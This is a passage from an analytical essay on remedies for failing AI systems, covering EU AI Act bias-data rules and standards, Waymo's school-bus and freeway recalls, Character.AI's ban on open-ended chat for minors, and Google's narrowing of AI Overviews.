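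The other proposal concerned the personal data needed to find bias. Checking whether a program fails more often on patients of one ethnic group usually requires knowing which patients belong to it, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Article 10 lets vendors of high-risk systems use the data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. Vendors must also protect the data and delete it afterwards. The Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI, with a looser test of necessity. In March 2026 the member states' governments, negotiating through the Council, asked to restore the strict test.

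This permission appears in an article about data, but half of its purpose is evaluation. A hospital could use the permission to test whether a program works badly for some patients and, if so, limit the program's use for them without retraining it. If only vendors had the permission, hospitals would depend on them for that test.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The delay covers the duties on testing and risk management as well as those on data.

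In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a revision of the medical device laws, to move medical devices to a part of the EU AI Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through the device laws. Device makers in Europe had made much the same argument as AdvaMed, that one set of rules for each device is enough.

### Who writes the standards

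The Commission justified the delay mainly by the lateness of the technical standards. The AI Act asks for "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the details to standards committees. A vendor that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. It can choose another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough.

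In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. It treated data quality, risk management, accuracy and robustness as separate subjects, but included monitoring after release under quality management. AdvaMed wants the FDA to leave monitoring under quality management too.

The international bodies ISO and IEC also publish AI standards, through a joint committee called SC 42. The table is current to the end of 2025, when CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main European standards ready by late 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a European draft.

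| Subject | International (ISO/IEC) | European, for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 5259, parts 1 to 5: published 2024–25 | prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias: drafts |
| Testing and accuracy | TS 4213 on classifiers (2022) and 24029-2 on robustness (2023): published | prEN 18229-2: draft |
| Risk management | 23894: published 2023 | prEN 18228: draft |
| Monitoring | Part of 42001 on management systems: published 2023; 24970 on logging: draft | Part of prEN 18286 on quality management: draft |

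The international work covered data most completely, with five published documents that define measures of data quality and describe how to manage them. The published documents on testing dealt with narrower matters, such as how to calculate a classifier's accuracy, and monitoring had no series of its own. The European list covered the three areas more evenly. Its first draft to go out for public comment, in October 2025, covers quality management, including monitoring.

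Experts join these committees through national standards bodies, and most are volunteers whose employers pay for their time. This favours organisations that can spare an engineer for several years. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the European committee on AI. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% came from civil society. Hospitals and patients have even less time to attend than campaign groups.

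Standards written by a committee full of companies may suit companies without favouring data. The vendors' engineers know how the systems work, and a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. Some of the companies also sell testing or compliance services and would profit from stricter rules on evaluation. The Observatory's count shows who could have influenced the drafts, which is weaker evidence than a record of what each member changed.

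### Whether the rules lean towards data

US rules do not favor data over testing or monitoring, except in offering an easier route to retraining. The FDA's consultation was about performance after release, and the agency has since funded monitoring and evaluation. ONC's label treated data, testing and monitoring alike, and ONC removed the whole label. The greater danger is that decision-support tools will have few federal rules of any kind.

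The European rules slightly favour data work. The AI Act covers all the remedies, but it describes data work in more detail than accuracy or monitoring, and the international standards for data are further along. A vendor with a limited compliance budget would probably begin with the duties that have a clear list of tasks. The Act could therefore shift spending towards data, even though it gives monitoring the same legal force.

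Rules might favor data duties even without vendors' explanations, because these duties are easier to write and to audit. A training set exists before the sale and one company holds it, so a regulator can ask what is in it. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether the files include portable X-rays, but checking how many collapsed lungs the program missed last year requires records from every hospital that used it. Those records raise privacy questions, and some of the diagnoses will arrive months late.

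Regulators also have the most power just before a product goes on sale, when they can refuse permission. After that, a hospital may have built its routines around the product, and withdrawing it could harm patients too. A minimum accuracy is hard to set in law because a reasonable figure for a program that sorts routine scans could be reckless for one that rules out a stroke. Legislators can agree far more easily that data should be representative. Concern about discrimination also favors rules about data. Civil rights groups and researchers, who were not speaking for vendors, had drawn attention to unrepresentative data well before the Act, with strong evidence such as the face-recognition audits.

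The documents offer some evidence of a different kind of vendor influence. Device makers asked the FDA to leave monitoring within their own quality systems, and the Commission's request for standards also placed it there, though there is no evidence that one led to the other. Inside a quality system, the vendor writes the monitoring procedure, keeps the results and decides when a decline in performance is serious enough to act on. An inspector can confirm that the company followed its procedure without learning whether the device still works. Public results, such as the dashboards planned under the ECRI contract, would let a hospital see a decline without waiting for the vendor to report it.

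## When limiting use becomes the fix

Even when a system obviously keeps failing, someone has to decide whether to stop using it. The hospital in Michigan controlled its sepsis alerts, so it could pause them when nurses complained. People outside the organisation that runs a system have to persuade the vendor to limit it or find an authority that can order a limit. Restrictions, broadly defined, followed about a fifth to a quarter of the incidents in the press collections described earlier. A dispute over driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, shows how a vendor can resist a restriction. The public record of the dispute is unusually full because the city's school buses carry cameras.

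### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, cameras in Austin recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing school buses that had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Atlanta.

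Waymo's engineers found a software fault that month, which the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority, and installed the update on all its cars between 5 and 17 November.

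On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that they knew of 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

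Some of the five violations may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update, and bus camera footage can't distinguish those cars from ones on which the update had failed.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had suspended service during those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses.

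The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo filed it on 10 December, more than three weeks after updating the last of them, so the filing recorded the repair but did not change how the vehicles drove. Waymo also tried to fix the problem by collecting data with the district and its school buses for a day.

The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January Austin had counted 23, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since the previous May. Austin again asked for a halt during bus hours.

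### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of the later violations had a cause that the software update could not fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot give orders, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo then sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed it.

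The table compares remedies for this one event. The judgements are inferences from the NTSB's account, which does not explain why the worker gave the wrong answer.

| Remedy | Would the car have stayed where it was? |
|---|---|
| The November software update | No. The car had the update, stopped correctly and then followed the answer |
| More recordings of buses to train on | Only if the car had become sure enough not to ask |
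| Better pictures and training for remote workers | Perhaps, depending on why the worker was wrong |
| A second worker who must confirm any "No" | Probably, if the second person looked independently |
| A rule that the car waits if its own sensors suggest a stop arm is out | Yes, if the sensors had picked up the arm |
| No driving during bus hours | Yes. The district's morning window ran until 9:30 |

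The limit is the only remedy in the table that would have worked without anyone knowing the cause. Waymo had refused it seven weeks earlier on the grounds that it had repaired the cause it knew about.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote workers and the criteria they used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus. Waymo blamed only the software in its recall report, filed a week later.

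Retraining the worker who made the mistake in the January violation would leave Waymo's design unchanged. Waymo had written the question, chosen what the worker could see and decided that one word was enough to move the car. When the car is in doubt, waiting delays it by about a minute, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. A design that took this into account would treat the two answers differently.

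In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This supports the district's complaint, since an unfinished rollout cannot explain those later incidents. NHTSA has not reached a finding yet, but it could demand a new or wider recall.

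Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That period includes the summer holiday, and violations can go uncited. Still, if the cars have stopped passing buses, Waymo fixed the problem without the limit, and Austin kept its taxis in the meantime. Waymo has not published what it changed.

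### What American recall law accepts

Federal law lets a manufacturer remedy a defective car by repairing it, replacing it, or refunding the price less an allowance for wear, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *§30120 Remedies for defects and noncompliance*. If the manufacturer chooses repair and does not fix the car adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund the buyer, according to the text in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30120*.

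Recall law is designed for companies that sell their cars to others. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it would be paying any refund to itself. It also doesn't have to send recall letters, because it is the only owner. School districts and passengers learn about recalls from the news or by searching NHTSA's website. For a robotaxi, repair is therefore the only one of the three remedies with any practical effect, and it is nearly always a software change.

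A limit on where or when a car may drive is not on the list, but Waymo has used such limits. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and calls these restrictions an "interim remedy". In its acknowledgement, NHTSA (2026) marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report once it had a remedy.

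NHTSA has a good reason for this. If a limit counted as a full remedy, a company could leave a defect in place for years and call it settled. But the result is odd in Waymo's two recalls. The flood recall was officially incomplete, although Waymo had restricted every car within a day. The school-bus recall was complete before Waymo filed it, yet its cars kept passing buses. A company that wants to close a case has to offer a repair, so it has a reason to look for a software fault whatever the actual mix of causes.

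### The freeway ban

States decide who may drive, so they also decide whether a computer may. NHTSA's recall process doesn't cover that question, because federal law deals with the safety of vehicles. Texas has barred its cities and other local bodies from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin's school district could only make requests and threaten to sue. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues driverless-car permits and can restrict them.

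The California case began with road works. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past warning signs into closed construction zones around Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said its software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or had failed to recognise the zones, according to The Washington Times (2026). The company stopped freeway driving while it worked on a repair and resumed it on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

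This repair did not work either. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the company's driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesman said the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, for the second time that year.

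On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to follow hand signals from police at junctions, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other was over closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on that remedy, and the cars stay off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

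Nobody had been hurt in the school-bus violations either, so the severity of harm does not explain why one dispute ended in a ban and the other did not. The burden of proof was different, because the district in Austin had to convince Waymo that its repair had failed, while in California Waymo has to convince the DMV that its next repair works.

### The case against a broad limit

The best argument for Waymo's refusal is its safety record. The company says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 95% fewer serious crashes, than human drivers. If those figures are right, taking its cars off the road could hurt more people than it protects.

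Suppose that over some distance human drivers would injure 12 pedestrians and Waymo's cars would injure one. Suppose also that a ban during school bus hours would shift half of that driving to human drivers, and that the remaining trips would be made on foot, by bus or not at all. The ban would then replace one injury with six, so it would be worthwhile only if Waymo's cars would have caused more than five further injuries over that distance by passing school buses. In Austin, those hours total more than eight each school day and include both rush hours, so a ban would affect many trips.

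Human drivers are also a poor standard for behaviour around school buses. Blad reports an estimate by state school-transport directors that they illegally pass stopped buses about 42 million times a year. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers.

Waymo's figures are averages over all streets and hours, though, and the district was complaining about one situation in which the cars had a known fault. The company says its cars also do better than human drivers in that situation. To check this, an outsider would need to know how often the cars meet a stopped bus, a number NHTSA requested in December 2025. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of these encounters a week across the country.

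The absence of collisions also proves little about the risk. Austin and Atlanta had counted 32 violations by late January. If each carried the same independent risk of a collision, 32 without one would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 9% per violation. The true risk is probably far lower, because the cars' sensors can still detect a child while passing a bus, but 32 violations are too few to confirm that.

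Something similar applies to the only known case of a Waymo car hitting a child near a school, in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. She ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns the braking, whereas NHTSA (2026) is asking whether the car should already have been more cautious so close to a school at drop-off time.

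The record is therefore a strong argument against taking Waymo's cars off the streets for eight hours a day, but only a weak argument against narrower limits. Waymo's response to the flood showed that it could change its maps and operating conditions within a day. The same controls might have kept its cars away from bus stops at pick-up times, with a small fraction of the disruption to service.

### Character.AI and its younger users

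Some companies have restricted their own products without being ordered to. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots.

The company first tried repairs, and over the following months it introduced a separate, more strictly filtered model for under-18s, messages pointing users to a crisis line, reminders about time spent, and weekly reports for parents. More families sued. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about how companion chatbots affect children. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban these chatbots for minors.

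The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. It cited questions from regulators and news reports about how this kind of chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. The earlier repairs had treated the problem as characters writing harmful things, which a better filter could fix. No filter will help if the danger is that a lonely 14-year-old spends every evening with a character, so the company would have to redesign the product or bar users of that age.

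Character.AI presented the ban as its own decision, and no court had found it liable. But it faced several wrongful-death claims and a possible law requiring the same thing. It could also afford to lose its under-18 users, who made up less than 10% of the total, according to its chief executive. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

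### Google's AI Overviews

Google took a much smaller step. Its AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Soon after they launched in the United States in May 2024, people shared examples that advised putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a blog post at the end of that month that the summaries generally did not hallucinate the way other language models do. She attributed their errors to the system misreading a question or a web page, or to a lack of good information. For example, hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire. She also blamed faked screenshots and nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Her post combined a data explanation with a misuse explanation.

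A vendor can blame the data and limit use in the same announcement, as Google did. It restricted satire and forum posts as sources, but it also stopped showing summaries for some kinds of question where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. These limits don't fit the simplest version of the claim about vendors, under which Google would have changed only its sources.

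The limits on health were not tight enough. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews had given misleading medical advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which specialists called the opposite of what patients need. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a person with serious liver disease might mistake their result for a healthy one and skip a follow-up appointment. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate.

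Within days, the AI summaries had disappeared for two of the searches about liver tests. The Guardian found that slightly reworded searches still produced them. Google would not comment on individual removals. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the change but objected that switching off individual results did not address the larger problem of AI health summaries.

A limit this narrow works much like a patch. It covers only the questions a journalist happened to try, so a patient who types an abbreviation still gets the old answer.

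### What came before each limit

| Case | Known harm | Who could impose a limit | What the vendor would give up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | No injuries; children in danger on video | No local authority | Over eight hours of every school day in Austin | Waymo refused |
| Waymo, freeways | No injuries reported | California's DMV | Freeway trips | Ban, which Waymo extended to other states |
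| Character.AI | Deaths, according to the families' lawsuits | Congress or a court, in time | Open-ended chat for under 10% of users | The company's own ban |
| Google, liver tests | No identified victim | Nobody directly | Summaries for two searches | Quiet removal |

Lawsuits, visible victims and an authority with power over the vendor all appear in the table, but none appears in every case that ended in a limit. Google faced the least pressure and gave up the least. Waymo gave up freeways only after a ban in one state, and would have lost a large part of its Austin business by agreeing to the district's hours. This suggests that the pressure needed depends on how much the vendor would lose by accepting the limit, though four cases chosen for their prominence can't establish a rule. The face-recognition moratoria of 2020 loosely fit this pattern, since companies announced them during mass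 protests and without an order.

The vendor's explanation also affected how easily it could refuse a limit. Waymo could tell Austin that it had found and repaired the fault, which made a halt seem unnecessary. It had no repair to offer for flooded roads, and it restricted its cars the same day. This supports part of the claim about vendors' framing, but the explanation that took the place of a limit in Austin was about software and had little to do with data.

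### Where the users go

People who lose access to a system still want what it gave them. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. A teenager shut out of Character.AI can open another app, perhaps one with no filters, crisis messages or lawyers trying to prevent lawsuits. A 16-year-old can also claim to be 18, which is why the company introduced age checks along with its ban. The company reduced hours gradually to soften the distress that losing the chats could cause teenagers who relied on them.

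Nobody has published a good measurement of where Character.AI's teenage users went. The nearest evidence comes from American state laws that require pornography sites to check ages. David Lang and colleagues (2025) found that after such laws took effect, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48%. They measured searches rather than visits, and adults made many of those searches. But the result suggests that a limit at one company can send a large share of its users to a less careful competitor. A rule for the whole market avoids some of this if regulators also enforce it against small companies.

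Limiting one product can shift people to another, sometimes from the same company. After Google removed the liver-test summaries, TechCrunch found that users could still put the same question to AI Mode, Google's search chatbot, from the search page. In Austin, passengers without a Waymo would mostly have gone to human drivers, who have a worse safety record by Waymo's figures. In a hospital, restricting a program usually leaves doctors working without it, and they will miss some cases too.

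A limit on use needs testing as much as a repair does, and it needs a condition for when it will be lifted. California's DMV set such a condition for Waymo but left the company to work out what evidence would meet it. Character.AI's ban came with no published test of whether it makes teenagers safer, so neither the company nor its critics can easily show whether it should be kept or lifted.
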